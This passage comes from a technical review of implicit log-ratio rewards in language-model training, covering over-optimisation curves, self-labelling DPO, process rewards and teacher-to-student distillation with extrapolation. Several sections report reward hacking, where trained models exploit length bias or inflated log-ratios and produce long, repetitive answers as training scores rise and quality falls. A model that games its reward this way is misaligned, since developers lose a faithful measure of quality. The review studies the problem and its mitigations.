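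Fein and colleagues interpret these correlations as a bias in the reward models towards or against the style of particular language models. The correlations also give reason to doubt that a cross-family log-ratio will approximate a useful reward. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation in how the answers rank. Fein and colleagues pooled answers to different prompts, so the relationship within a single prompt could be stronger.

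### Single words and three model families

The 54 prompts are two questions, each worded 27 ways. They show that the result doesn't depend on exact wording, but they don't test whether the same preferences affect advice about a career or a family dispute. The 2025 paper searched for longer high-scoring answers and found similar patterns, but it used scores from explicit reward models, not log-ratios between language models.

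A model's preference for certain words may also be a poor guide to how it behaves. The Qwen-based reward models of Christian and colleagues favoured communion words more than the Llama-based ones did, yet in the politeness scenarios of Murthy and colleagues, Qwen generally gave less weight to kindness than Llama. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different model sizes, and one tested reward models while the other tested language models. But it would be a mistake to infer from a model's preference for the word "love" that it will respond kindly.

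The detailed evidence covers the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, all from 2024. The reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves had only 2 or 3 billion parameters. Newer families may differ on other values or by different amounts.

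## Models trained on their own implicit rewards

A developer who feeds a model's log-ratio back into that model's own training has the true starting checkpoint, so there is no reference mismatch. Reward hacking remains a problem, and these methods let us study it separately from the mismatch. Several of them have produced better models, but the gains usually depended on something besides the log-ratio, such as a length correction, old preference data or a steady supply of newly graded answers.

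### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how reward hacking grows as optimisation continues. They used one reward model in place of human raters, trained a second on its labels, and optimised language models against the second. For reinforcement learning, the score from the first model, which stands for true quality, followed the curve

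true score = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and is back to zero at d = e^(a/b). In terms of KL divergence, the best model therefore comes at about 14% of the divergence that wipes out the whole gain.

DPO has no separate reward model to hack, but it produces a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved away from the reference, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter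 of a single pass through the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two responses instead of an ever wider one, deteriorated less.

The 2022 formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in win rate is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

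Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the DPO loss constrains the model. When both responses in a pair become less likely, the lost probability can go to responses that nobody compared. Penalising length during training changed the curve but didn't remove the decline, and may have made it worse. The log-ratio's accuracy on preference pairs didn't predict the decline either, and among models of the same size it had no visible relationship with the quality of the summaries. *Ultra-DPO* also found that accuracy and win rate can diverge.

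### A DPO model that labels its own answers

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DICE, which starts from a model already trained with DPO. In each round, the model writes 16 answers to every prompt. The developer scores them by log-ratio, pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and runs DPO on these pairs. Training starts from the current model, which is also the reference. The next round's scores are the log-ratios between the newest model and the one before it.

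No new information about people's preferences enters this loop. In the original three-response example, training raised the probability of C, the best response, from 0.2 to 0.529. If every round reached the KL-penalised optimum for its reward, a round of self-labelling would multiply the probabilities by the same factors again and, after rescaling them to sum to 1, take C to 0.801. Halving β in the original training would have produced exactly the same model. The loop therefore pushes the model further in the direction it has already moved, which also amplifies any errors in the reward. Real runs differ from this ideal, partly because DICE keeps only the best and worst answers.

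One such error is a preference for longer answers. In the first round, the preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues subtract α times an answer's length from its score, and search for the α that makes preferred and rejected answers equally long on average. The search uses only the model's own answers and needs no labels. They also draw some of each round's pairs from UltraFeedback, the preference dataset used to train the original DPO model.

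The table shows how Zephyr 7B did on AlpacaEval 2 after one round. Its length-corrected win rate before DICE was 12.7%.

| Length penalty α | Share of old pairs | Length-corrected win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 13.3 | 2,570 |
| 0.023 (chosen by the search) | none | 18.9 | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | none | 14.4 | 876 |
| 0 | half | 15.9 | 2,600 |
| 0.023 | half | 19.0 | 1,848 |

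The log-ratio alone improved Zephyr by less than one point. The length penalty accounts for most of the remaining improvement, and replay added almost nothing in this round once the penalty was in place. But over two rounds, an equal mix of old and new pairs gave the best result.

After two rounds of the full method, Zephyr reached 20.7%, and a Llama 3 8B model rose from 18.2% to 27.6%. Two more rounds of DPO on the old pairs alone lowered Zephyr's score to 5.0%, so answers from the current model clearly helped. Chen and colleagues chose β by its results on AlpacaEval 2, so an outside judge guided the training. But the models also improved on Arena-Hard, a second benchmark, where Llama went from 22.3% to 39.1%. The improvement did not continue beyond three rounds.

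The implicit reward was surprisingly good at judging its own model's answers. On 500 pairs that Zephyr wrote, it agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained from the same checkpoint on the same data. Lin and colleagues had found the explicit reward better in a similar loop. The two studies used different language models and different measures, and GPT-4o may share the log-ratio's bias toward long answers, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

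### Token scores from final answers

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, which gives the developer a label for every new solution. But a single label for a long solution doesn't show where it went wrong. A process reward model scores each step instead, and training one normally requires a label for each step. One common way to get these labels is to sample eight continuations from each of ten steps and count how many end correctly, for a total of 80 continuations per problem.

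Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid this cost by using a log-ratio. Let r(y) be β times the log-ratio of a complete answer, and q be β times the log-ratio of the tokens written so far. Then

q = β · log( average of e^(r(y)/β) over the reference model's ways of finishing the answer ).

By definition, e^(r(y)/β) is the trained model's probability for the whole answer divided by the reference model's. When we average this ratio over the reference model's completions, the reference model's probabilities for those completions cancel. The trained model's probabilities for them sum to one, so the average equals the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the tokens already written. In the three-response example, after the shared first token, the reference model produces B 60% of the time and C 40% of the time. The formula gives log(0.6 × 0.973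 + 0.4 × 2.646) = 0.496, the same score we found for that token earlier.

This holds for any two models with the same vocabulary, even without a KL penalty or a finished training run. It guarantees that the scores for partial answers are consistent with the model's own scores for complete ones, but not that those scores are right.

Training therefore needs only a mark for each complete answer. The loss is

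−log σ(r(y)) if the final answer is correct, and −log(1 − σ(r(y))) if it is wrong.

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, and also with DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions. They then used the scores to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions from three language models. The picks were right 48.4% of the time with the loss above and 50.4% with DPO. With their version of Math-Shepherd, which relies on sampled continuations, the picks were right 47.8% of the time, and the method took about 39 times as much computation as the loss above.

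Much of this success didn't come from reward training. A single solution was right about 39% of the time, and choosing among solutions by the original Llama's plain log-probability already raised this to 45.8%. Reward training also made the model worse at solving problems itself, with its accuracy falling from 45.2% to 25.8% after DPO and to 28.6% after training with the loss above.

### Frozen and updated rewards

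PRIME uses these token scores in reinforcement learning and keeps retraining the reward as it goes. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, start with three copies of one model: the model to be improved, the reward model and a fixed reference. The reward model and the reference are identical at first, so every token scores zero. Each training step then has four parts:

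1. The model writes four answers to each of 256 prompts, and a checker grades them. Prompts that are too easy or too hard drop out.
2. The log-ratio between the reward model and the reference gives every token a reward.
3. The reward model takes a training step on the new grades, using the loss above.
4. The main model takes a reinforcement learning step on both the token rewards and the grades.

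In the last part, the advantage of a token at position t is

sum from t to the end of (token reward − average token reward in the other answers) + (grade − average grade of the other answers).

For example, if an answer is correct and one of the other three is too, the second bracket is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 for every token in that answer. The first bracket varies from token to token.

After 240 steps of training with PRIME, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.0% on seven maths and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for a model trained on the grades alone. Both started at 28.8%. PRIME needed 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward, although each step took 680 seconds instead of 531.

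Cui and colleagues also tested whether the reward model needs updating during training. They trained one in advance on 500,000 extra solutions, then compared freezing it with continuing to update it. The frozen model distinguished right answers from wrong ones well at first, but its accuracy fell steadily as the main model changed. With updates, reward accuracy rose. The main model also did better with updates, and did best when the reward model began as a copy of the starting checkpoint, with no advance training.

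PRIME's result with a frozen reward is the clearest evidence that an implicit reward becomes less accurate as a model trains against it. The result probably understates the risk of using someone else's checkpoint, because PRIME adds the checker's grades to the token rewards. Without those grades, nothing would have corrected the model as the frozen reward lost accuracy.

Cui and colleagues describe the token rewards as potential-based shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The best policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if the added rewards have the same total for every answer to a prompt. Here they add up to the log-ratio of the complete answer, which differs between answers, so an inaccurate log-ratio can still favour a wrong one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that summing imperfect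 process rewards also amplifies their errors and lets a model exploit steps with undeservedly high scores.

In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) question the token scores because training on final answers constrains only their sum. An answer with a total of 2 fits its grade equally well whether its two halves score 1 and 1 or 5 and −3. This is compatible with the formula for q, which would determine every token score if the grades determined the reward of every possible answer. Real training grades only a few answers, and the token scores also depend on the rewards of the ungraded ones.

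A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on final answers scored 25.4 out of 100 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a reward model can find the faulty step in a solution. Gao and colleagues raised that result to 39.1 by training the score of every partial answer, divided by its length, to predict whether the full answer would be correct. With 8 billion parameters, the result rose only from 42.2 to 45.6.

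They also compared several rewards in reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five maths benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 14.5 | 33.5 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| PRIME | 15.2 | 34.4 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| Checker and DPO log-ratio | 14.0 | 34.3 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| Checker and partial-answer scores | 16.3 | 36.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |

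PRIME helped the Qwen models a little and the Llama models not at all, a much weaker result than its developers reported. Scores trained on partial answers did better than the checker alone on all four models, though only slightly on the Llama models. Gao and colleagues still update their reward with newly graded answers, because the chance that a partial solution leads to a correct answer depends on the model that finishes it, and that model keeps changing. This reason applies to any such score.

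Tasks without right and wrong answers need another source of labels. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) describes a version for AI agents that learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, with the previous policy as the reference. Each label only has to show which attempt went better, but a person or an automated judge still has to compare each new pair.

### A reward from demonstrations alone

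Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, without using preferences or grades. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) nevertheless extract a reward from it. They prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour.

The proof uses Q and V as before, except that the values now include a bonus for randomness instead of a KL penalty. The reward for token t is Qₜ − Vₜ₊₁, the value of choosing it minus the value of the text that results. IQ-Learn, an existing method, looks for the Q that makes the expert's total reward as large as possible compared with V₀, the best total anyone could expect from the prompt. Each token adds to the text in a predictable way, and the value after the last token is zero, so the terms can be regrouped:

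sum of (Qₜ − Vₜ₊₁) − V₀ = sum of (Qₜ − Vₜ) = log-probability of the expert's answer.

The last step holds because a token's log-probability is its Q minus V. Supervised fine-tuning maximises this same quantity.

The log-probability alone makes a bad reward because it favours short answers. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through the same fine-tuning run. The resulting log-ratio reflects what the second half of the training changed. They use this reward to continue training the finished model with reinforcement learning on the same prompts.

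GPT-4o preferred the new model to the fine-tuned one in 57% to 67% of AlpacaEval comparisons, across four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Without the baseline, the figure was between 45% and 51%, so the extra training either had no effect or made the model worse. A checkpoint from about halfway through fine-tuning worked best as the baseline, because earlier checkpoints give large but noisy rewards and later ones are too similar to the finished model.

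The choice of baseline is practical, because the fine-tuning loss contains no reference model. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng et al., 2025) also derives supervised fine-tuning as reward learning, but it assumes a KL penalty towards the base model, which makes the base model the reference. The reference term is constant during training, so it drops out of the loss. The same fine-tuned checkpoint can therefore be interpreted with or without the base model as the reference.

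Li and colleagues prove that a model's improvement on the true reward is at least its improvement on their reward minus 2 × (maximum length) × (largest error in any token's reward). For answers of up to 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, the subtracted term is 10, so a measured gain smaller than 10 doesn't guarantee any improvement on the true reward. The largest error over all possible texts is likely to be far above 0.01. The win rates are better evidence than the bound, though they come from a single AI judge and apparently weren't corrected for length.

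### Protection without fresh labels

Someone who trains on the log-ratio from someone else's model can copy the length penalty from DICE, since it requires only new answers and their lengths, not labels. But the penalty corrects only the bias towards long answers, and the summarisation experiments show that a model can over-optimise in other ways. KL divergence, which also requires no labels, measures how far the model has moved. It isn't enough to work out where true quality peaks, because the constants in the curve come from measurements of true quality.

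Replay requires the original preference pairs, which are public for Zephyr, but a developer who keeps the reward secret may well keep the data secret too. Of the protections, updating the reward has the best evidence but uses the most labels. PRIME graded 1,024 answers at every step, or roughly 250,000 in 240 steps. A program can grade that many maths answers, but it can't grade answers for tact or honesty.

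A developer can use a small number of labels to decide when to stop training. With 400 comparisons between the new model and the old one, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 60% to 50%. The comparisons won't fix the reward, but they let the developer go back to the best checkpoint before the decline. The developer can't use the log-ratio to detect the decline, because it may keep rising while the answers get worse.

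## Pushing a student past its teacher with a scaled log-ratio

A developer can also use the log-ratio of one model to train another. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang and colleagues) does this with ExOPD, a method that rewards a student model for following the change that training made to a teacher and for taking that change further. In their tests, the student outperformed its teacher on competition maths. Other groups got mixed results, sometimes worse than no training. Two later methods, REOPD and D²-OPD, are meant to keep the student from following errors in the log-ratio.

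### Distillation as reward maximisation

Distillation trains a student on the output of a teacher. In on-policy distillation the student writes the responses, and the teacher only supplies the probability it would have given each token. Training lowers the KL divergence between student and teacher, which means that the student π_θ maximises the average, over its own responses, of

log π_teacher − log π_θ.

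We can add and subtract the log-probability of any reference model and regroup the terms:

( log π_teacher − log π_ref ) − ( log π_θ − log π_ref ).

The left bracket is the teacher's log-ratio. The right bracket averages to the KL divergence between the student and the reference. On-policy distillation is therefore KL-penalised training with the teacher's log-ratio as the reward and β equal to 1. The choice of reference doesn't matter because π_ref cancels. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, omit π_ref and treat the teacher's plain log-probability as the reward, with a bonus for randomness in place of the KL penalty.

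Yang and colleagues put a weight λ on the reward, so that the student maximises

λ · (average log-ratio of the teacher) − KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

The formula for the KL-penalised optimum gives the target that the student now moves towards:

log π = λ · log π_teacher + (1 − λ) · log π_ref + a constant for each prompt.

The target is the reference when λ is 0, the teacher when λ is 1, and a blend of the two in between. When λ is above 1, the target lies beyond the teacher. Yang and colleagues call this reward extrapolation. In the three-response example, response C has a probability of 0.2 under the reference and 0.529 under the fine-tuned model. If the fine-tuned model is the teacher, setting λ to 1.25 raises C's probability to 0.612, and setting it to 1.5 raises it to 0.685.

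If the teacher were the exact optimum for some KL penalty β, the target would be the optimum for β/λ. Setting λ to 1.25 would then have the same effect as repeating the teacher's training with a penalty one fifth weaker. But Yang and colleagues trained their teachers with no KL penalty. The log-ratio still measures what training changed, but the algebra doesn't guarantee that amplifying that change produces more correct answers.

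*ErrOPD* (2026) writes out the update that ExOPD makes for each token. The token's log-probability rises or falls in proportion to

[ log π_teacher − log π_θ ] + (λ − 1) · [ log π_teacher − log π_ref ].

The pull towards the teacher fades as the student gets closer to it, but the extra push from the log-ratio doesn't, because neither model in the ratio changes during training. Each token gets credit only for its own scores, not for its effect on later tokens, so the student approaches the target token by token instead of for whole responses. In the example, this shortcut gives C a probability of 0.609 instead of 0.612, but such differences can build up over thousands of tokens.

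### The experiments on Qwen3-4B

Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two teachers from Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode switched off, one on 57,000 maths problems and the other on 25,000 coding problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They then distilled each teacher back into the original model, which also served as the reference. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four maths competitions and three coding benchmarks.

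| Model | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher for that subject | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Plain distillation (λ = 1) | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| ExOPD (λ = 1.25) | 48.0 | 62.1 |
| ExOPD with both teachers | 47.7 | 62.0 |

As λ increased from 0 to 1, accuracy and response length rose steadily from the student's level to the teacher's. With a λ of 1.25, the student beat the teacher in both subjects, but 1.5 could make training unstable and lower the scores. Yang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which the student learns to favour tokens whose log-ratio is very large only because of some bias. Responses kept getting longer as λ rose, possibly because the implicit reward favours length.

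In the run with both teachers, a single student outperformed each teacher on every benchmark in that teacher's subject. Extrapolating the model's weights, which takes less compute, scored 62.6% on code, slightly better than the student, but 45.0% on maths, below the maths teacher.

The student might have outperformed its teacher only because the teacher stopped training too early. To check, Yang and colleagues gave the maths teacher another 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and it reached 46.9%, still below ExOPD. But a maths teacher trained for 1,200 steps instead of 500 reached 51.9%, and ExOPD improved on that teacher by only 0.3 points. Much of the original gain may therefore have been progress the teacher would have made with longer training. On code, ExOPD still improved on the longer-trained teacher by 1.2 points.

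Overtaking the teacher here means getting more single attempts right, which doesn't require solving any new problems. Cui and colleagues looked for newly solved problems after plain distillation from two teachers trained by reinforcement learning. Given up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the untrained student solved 73 problems from three years of the AIME, an American maths competition. With 256 attempts, the distilled students solved 65 and 63, all of which the untrained student had also solved. Distillation had made correct solutions easier to sample. They didn't run this test on ExOPD.

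### How a student can exploit the log-ratio

Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.001 at some point in a response, the reference gives it 0.000001, and the relative probabilities of all other tokens are the same in both models. The rare token's log-ratio is 6.9.

| λ | Target probability of the rare token |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 1.25 | 0.6% |
| 1.5 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 50% |

The extrapolation may help if training raised this token's probability for a good reason. If the increase was a side effect, the student learns to write often a token that its teacher writes once in a thousand times. *PowerOPD* (2026) points out that log-ratios have no upper limit and that each update scales with them, so a few extreme tokens can destabilise training. Bad updates to early tokens also change the text the student has to continue, which spreads the problem to later tokens.

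A student can exploit its teacher even at equal weights. After Cui and colleagues distilled Qwen3-4B into the pretrained Qwen3-1.7B, 99.4% of the student's responses hit the limit of about 8,000 tokens, and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own responses hit the limit, and none were severely repetitive. Even before training, the student responses with the highest average per-token scores from the teacher tended to be long and repetitive.

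One likely reason is that repeated text is easy to predict, so the teacher and student assign it similar probabilities and the student receives almost no penalty for it. If 500 tokens average −0.2 and another 7,500 repeated tokens score 0, the average for the response is only −0.0125. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this kind of dilution and reports a run with models of the same two sizes in which the training score kept rising while performance dropped.

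Leaving responses that hit the limit out of the loss helped Cui and colleagues' student recover, raising its average accuracy from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a student already fine-tuned on worked solutions prevented the collapse and gave an average accuracy of 16.4%.

The score tracks quality more closely when the teacher is better matched. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a correct response scored higher than an incorrect one about 73% of the time with one teacher and 75% with another. The score became less reliable late in long responses, where the student's text may have drifted away from anything the teacher would write.

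### Choosing a reference for a larger teacher

Yang and colleagues also distilled a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters into two students, one with 1.7 billion and one with 4 billion. With each student's starting checkpoint as the reference, the smaller student reached 25.4% maths accuracy under ExOPD, compared with 23.1% under plain distillation, and the larger reached 45.3%, compared with 42.6%. Both students stayed well below the teacher's 59.7%.

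The student's checkpoint is the wrong reference for this teacher, so the log-ratio adds the difference between a large model and a small one to whatever the teacher's training changed. A mismatch like this can reverse a ranking of answers, but it does less damage in distillation. An equivalent form of the objective shows why:

(λ − 1) · (average log-ratio of the teacher) − KL(π_θ ‖ π_teacher).

When λ is 1.25, the reference affects only a term with a weight of 0.25. The other term is plain distillation.

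Reference correction removes the mismatch by using the teacher's checkpoint from before reinforcement learning as the reference. Yang and colleagues could not obtain that checkpoint for their 30-billion-parameter teacher, so they tested the idea with the maths and code teachers they had trained themselves. They used the original Qwen3-4B as the reference and the 1.7-billion-parameter model as the student. The correction improved ExOPD in both subjects, but it needs more computation because a larger reference model has to score every token.

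Developers often don't publish such intermediate checkpoints, so most people who download a teacher are in the same position as Yang and colleagues were with the large one. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) uses the difference between a teacher and its base model as the main training signal. It reports substantial gains over plain distillation on 14 maths, science and code benchmarks, with Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models.

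### Tests by other groups

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) repeated the Qwen3-4B experiment in *REOPD* and also found a gain in maths. Their maths teacher scored 46.0%, plain distillation 46.3% and ExOPD 47.5%. But on code, ExOPD with a λ of 1.25 scored 61.7%, below plain distillation (62.6%) and the teacher (63.5%).

Two groups tried ExOPD on other pairs of models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, distilled four teachers trained by reinforcement learning, each into the checkpoint it came from, and used that checkpoint as the reference. Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, distilled three teachers into Qwen3 students of different sizes. The table gives average maths accuracy in percent. The groups used different benchmarks, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

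| Tested by | Teacher | Student | Before training | Plain distillation | ExOPD | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | JustRL 1.5B | R1-Distill 1.5B | 39.00 | 52.90 | 49.87 | 55.30 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3 4B after RL | Qwen3 4B | 62.82 | 59.24 | 48.75 | 65.59 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B after RL | Llama 3.2 3B | 6.99 | 1.08 | 6.95 | 13.01 |
| Li and colleagues | Phi-4-mini after RL | Phi-4-mini | 15.13 | 12.90 | 12.22 | 17.96 |
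| Fang, Zhong and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B | 25.02 | 42.87 | 47.08 | 62.03 |
| Fang, Zhong and colleagues | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 1.7B | 25.02 | 43.15 | 44.97 | 73.82 |
| Fang, Zhong and colleagues | MiMo 7B | Qwen3 1.7B | 25.02 | 50.65 | 44.40 | 70.20 |
| Fang, Zhong and colleagues | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 4B | 36.07 | 62.79 | 67.10 | 73.82 |
| Fang, Zhong and colleagues | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 8B | 37.03 | 65.74 | 67.04 | 73.82 |

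No student trained with ExOPD overtook its teacher in these nine tests. ExOPD beat plain distillation with every Qwen3 teacher that Fang, Zhong and colleagues used, but scored more than 6 points lower with the MiMo teacher. In three of the four tests by Li and colleagues, the student was no better after training than before.

So using the true reference was not enough. Longer training may explain part of the difference from the original result. Yang and colleagues ran 50 steps and noted that more could harm generalisation, while Li and colleagues ran 500. In a single run on the R1-Distill pair with λ at 1.25, accuracy peaked by step 150 and then declined. Li and colleagues also had a smaller gain to extrapolate, since reinforcement learning had raised their Qwen3 teacher by 2.8 points, compared with about 31 for the maths teacher of Yang and colleagues. But plain distillation also made the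 student worse on three of the four pairs, so extrapolation is not the only cause.

Li and colleagues attribute the losses to noise. Estimating the update from a single sampled token is noisy, and the extra push adds noise that grows with (λ − 1)² and doesn't fade as the student nears the teacher. On the R1-Distill pair, the noise at λ = 2 was 12.6 times the noise at λ = 1. But noise can't explain the losses at λ = 1.25. The two parts of the update partly offset each other, so the noise was lowest near λ = 1.14. Since the formula for the noise is quadratic in λ, the noise at 1.25 should be slightly lower than at 1, yet accuracy had already fallen by 3 points.

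Their own method extrapolates the models' internal representations instead of the log-ratio. With it, the student's average ended slightly above the teacher's on all four pairs, but on three the margin was no larger than the usual variation between runs. The method works only if the student and teacher share an architecture and a starting checkpoint.

Fang, Zhong and colleagues found a different weakness, which is that the signal is stronger per token for style than for mathematics. They compared a Qwen3 teacher with an untrained student on 8,192 maths responses. The gap between the two models' log-probabilities averaged 1.23 on style tokens, such as formatting and linking phrases, and 0.35 on mathematical tokens. ExOPD scales up this gap when the student's starting checkpoint is the reference. Mathematical tokens were about eight times as common, so they still contributed more to the total,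 but much of the signal went into copying the teacher's style.

Their alternative sets the size of each update from the student's log-ratio against its own pretrained base, and makes the update only if the teacher favours the same direction. It beat ExOPD in all five of their tests. When they removed the teacher check, so that the student reinforced its own log-ratio, accuracy dropped to zero on all six benchmarks and every response ended within 13 tokens.

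Nearly all of this evidence comes from maths and code, where a program can check the answer, and most of it comes from Qwen models. It is weak evidence about extrapolating a teacher's politeness or caution. Li and colleagues warn that moving a student beyond its teacher could amplify biases and errors the teacher acquired from reinforcement learning, whereas plain distillation would only copy them.

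### Extrapolating where student and teacher agree

REOPD, published in August 2026, leaves the pull towards the teacher alone and gives the extra push a separate weight for each token. Let x be the token's log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the student. The weight is

q = exp( −(eˣ − x − 1) / 0.007 ).

The weight is 1 when the models agree exactly, about 0.5 when x is 0.1, and below 0.001 when x is 0.3. REOPD therefore extrapolates only on tokens where the student nearly matches the teacher, and stays close to plain distillation elsewhere.

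A factor γ, shared by all tokens in a batch, sets the overall strength. It rises when a larger share of the log-ratios remains after the weighting, falls when the remaining log-ratios are large, and cannot exceed 1. The effective λ for a token is 1 + γq. This λ averaged more than 1.8 by the end of training, so REOPD pushed the student much harder than ExOPD did, but selectively.

In maths, Sun and colleagues report 47.66% for REOPD and 47.47% for ExOPD, a difference of 7 answers out of 3,840. That is too small to mean much. Two of their plain distillation runs differ by about as much. The one in the main comparison scored 46.28%, and another, which is plain distillation because its extrapolation was set to zero, scored 46.48%.

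REOPD is useful in practice because it removes the search for a good λ. The best fixed value was 1.25 for maths and 1.5 for code. On code, REOPD scored 63.45% without that search, close to the 63.60% achieved with the best fixed value. Without the token weights, the maths score fell to 43.39%, below that of plain distillation.

The weighting measures only how much student and teacher agree, although Sun and colleagues call it reliability-adaptive. When the two agree and are both wrong, q is close to 1 and the extrapolation is strongest. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect such cases.

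### Limiting the distance from the teacher

With a fixed λ, the size of the log-ratio decides how far the target moves from the teacher, and this varies from token to token. Fang, Wang and Pei (2026), in *D2-OPD*, set the distance separately. At each point in a response, their method takes the teacher's 16 likeliest tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and builds the target

target ∝ teacher's probability · exp(b · d), with KL(target ‖ teacher) ≤ ε.

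The direction d combines two log-ratios, one comparing the teacher with its own earlier checkpoint and the other comparing it with the untrained student. The ratio whose comparison model is closer to the teacher gets more weight. The strength b can go up to 19, compared with 0.25 in ExOPD, but the method lowers b until the target is within the limit ε. When ε is 1, the target can put all its probability on a single token only if the teacher gives that token a probability of at least 37%.

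The limit also restricts improbable tokens. Take any set of tokens to which the teacher gives a total probability ρ, and let w be their total probability under the target. Treating the set and its complement as just two outcomes can only lower the KL divergence, so

w · log(w/ρ) + (1 − w) · log( (1 − w)/(1 − ρ) ) ≤ ε.

The terms that contain only w add up to minus the entropy of a two-way choice, which is never below −log 2. The term −(1 − w) · log(1 − ρ) is never negative, so we can drop it. This leaves w · log(1/ρ) − log 2 ≤ ε, or

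w ≤ (ε + log 2) / log(1/ρ).

When ε is 1, tokens that the teacher writes once in a thousand times can get at most 25% of the target's probability, and tokens it writes once in a million times can get at most 12%. When ε is 4, the limits are 68% and 34%. The bound shrinks slowly towards zero as tokens become rarer.

A fixed λ has no such bound. Fang, Wang and Pei prove that errors in the log-ratio can be tiny on average and still move any share of the target's probability onto tokens that the teacher almost never produces. This takes an extreme error at ExOPD's usual setting of λ = 1.25, where the log-ratio would have to be wrong by about 55 to give half the probability to a one-in-a-million token. At λ = 2, an error of about 14 would be enough.

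D²-OPD also changes how the student learns. It compares target and student on all 16 tokens instead of adjusting only the one the student sampled, and it uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction. This can raise the probability of tokens that the student rarely writes.

Fang, Wang and Pei tested the method on three pairs of Qwen3 models, each with a pretrained model as the student. For the two smaller teachers, ExOPD used the teacher's pretrained base as its reference. No reference checkpoint was available for the largest teacher, so ExOPD used the untrained student instead. The comparison also includes Direct-OPD, which transfers a teacher's log-ratio to a student with a different starting point. The table gives average maths accuracy in percent.

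| Teacher and student | Before training | Plain distillation | ExOPD | Direct-OPD | D²-OPD | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B to 4B | 19.58 | 27.57 | 32.08 | 34.11 | 47.19 | 77.80 |
| 4B to 1.7B | 4.84 | 14.22 | 20.02 | 18.26 | 22.31 | 34.67 |
| 30B to 8B, no teacher reference | 27.35 | 38.91 | 33.78 | 44.51 | 46.27 | 78.44 |

D²-OPD ranked first each time, though no student came near its teacher. D²-OPD's responses were among the shorter ones, while ExOPD's were generally much longer. Without a teacher reference, ExOPD used a substitute and fell 5 points below plain distillation. The substitute can't be the only cause, because Direct-OPD used the same one and gained almost 6 points. The two methods have the same kind of target in that setting, but Direct-OPD adjusts the weight on the log-ratio during training.

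The results come from one run per configuration, so small gaps may be due to chance. ExOPD with λ at 1 should match plain distillation, but in the 8B to 4B setting it scored 26.08% while plain distillation scored 27.57%. D²-OPD's 15-point lead over ExOPD in that setting is too large to dismiss as chance.

Most of that lead doesn't come from limiting the distance. When Fang, Wang and Pei removed both the KL limit and a softer penalty on distance, D²-OPD still scored 42.73%. With no extrapolation at all it scored 34.22%, which was still higher than ExOPD. In the setting without a teacher reference, accuracy rose from 43.21% to 48.45% when the limit ε was loosened from 1 to 16. A limit of 16 would let the target put all its probability on a token that the teacher writes once in nine million times. Restricting the target to the teacher's 16 most likely tokens may already exclude most of the tokens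 that a fixed λ would wrongly amplify.

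## Training larger models on the log-ratio of small public checkpoints

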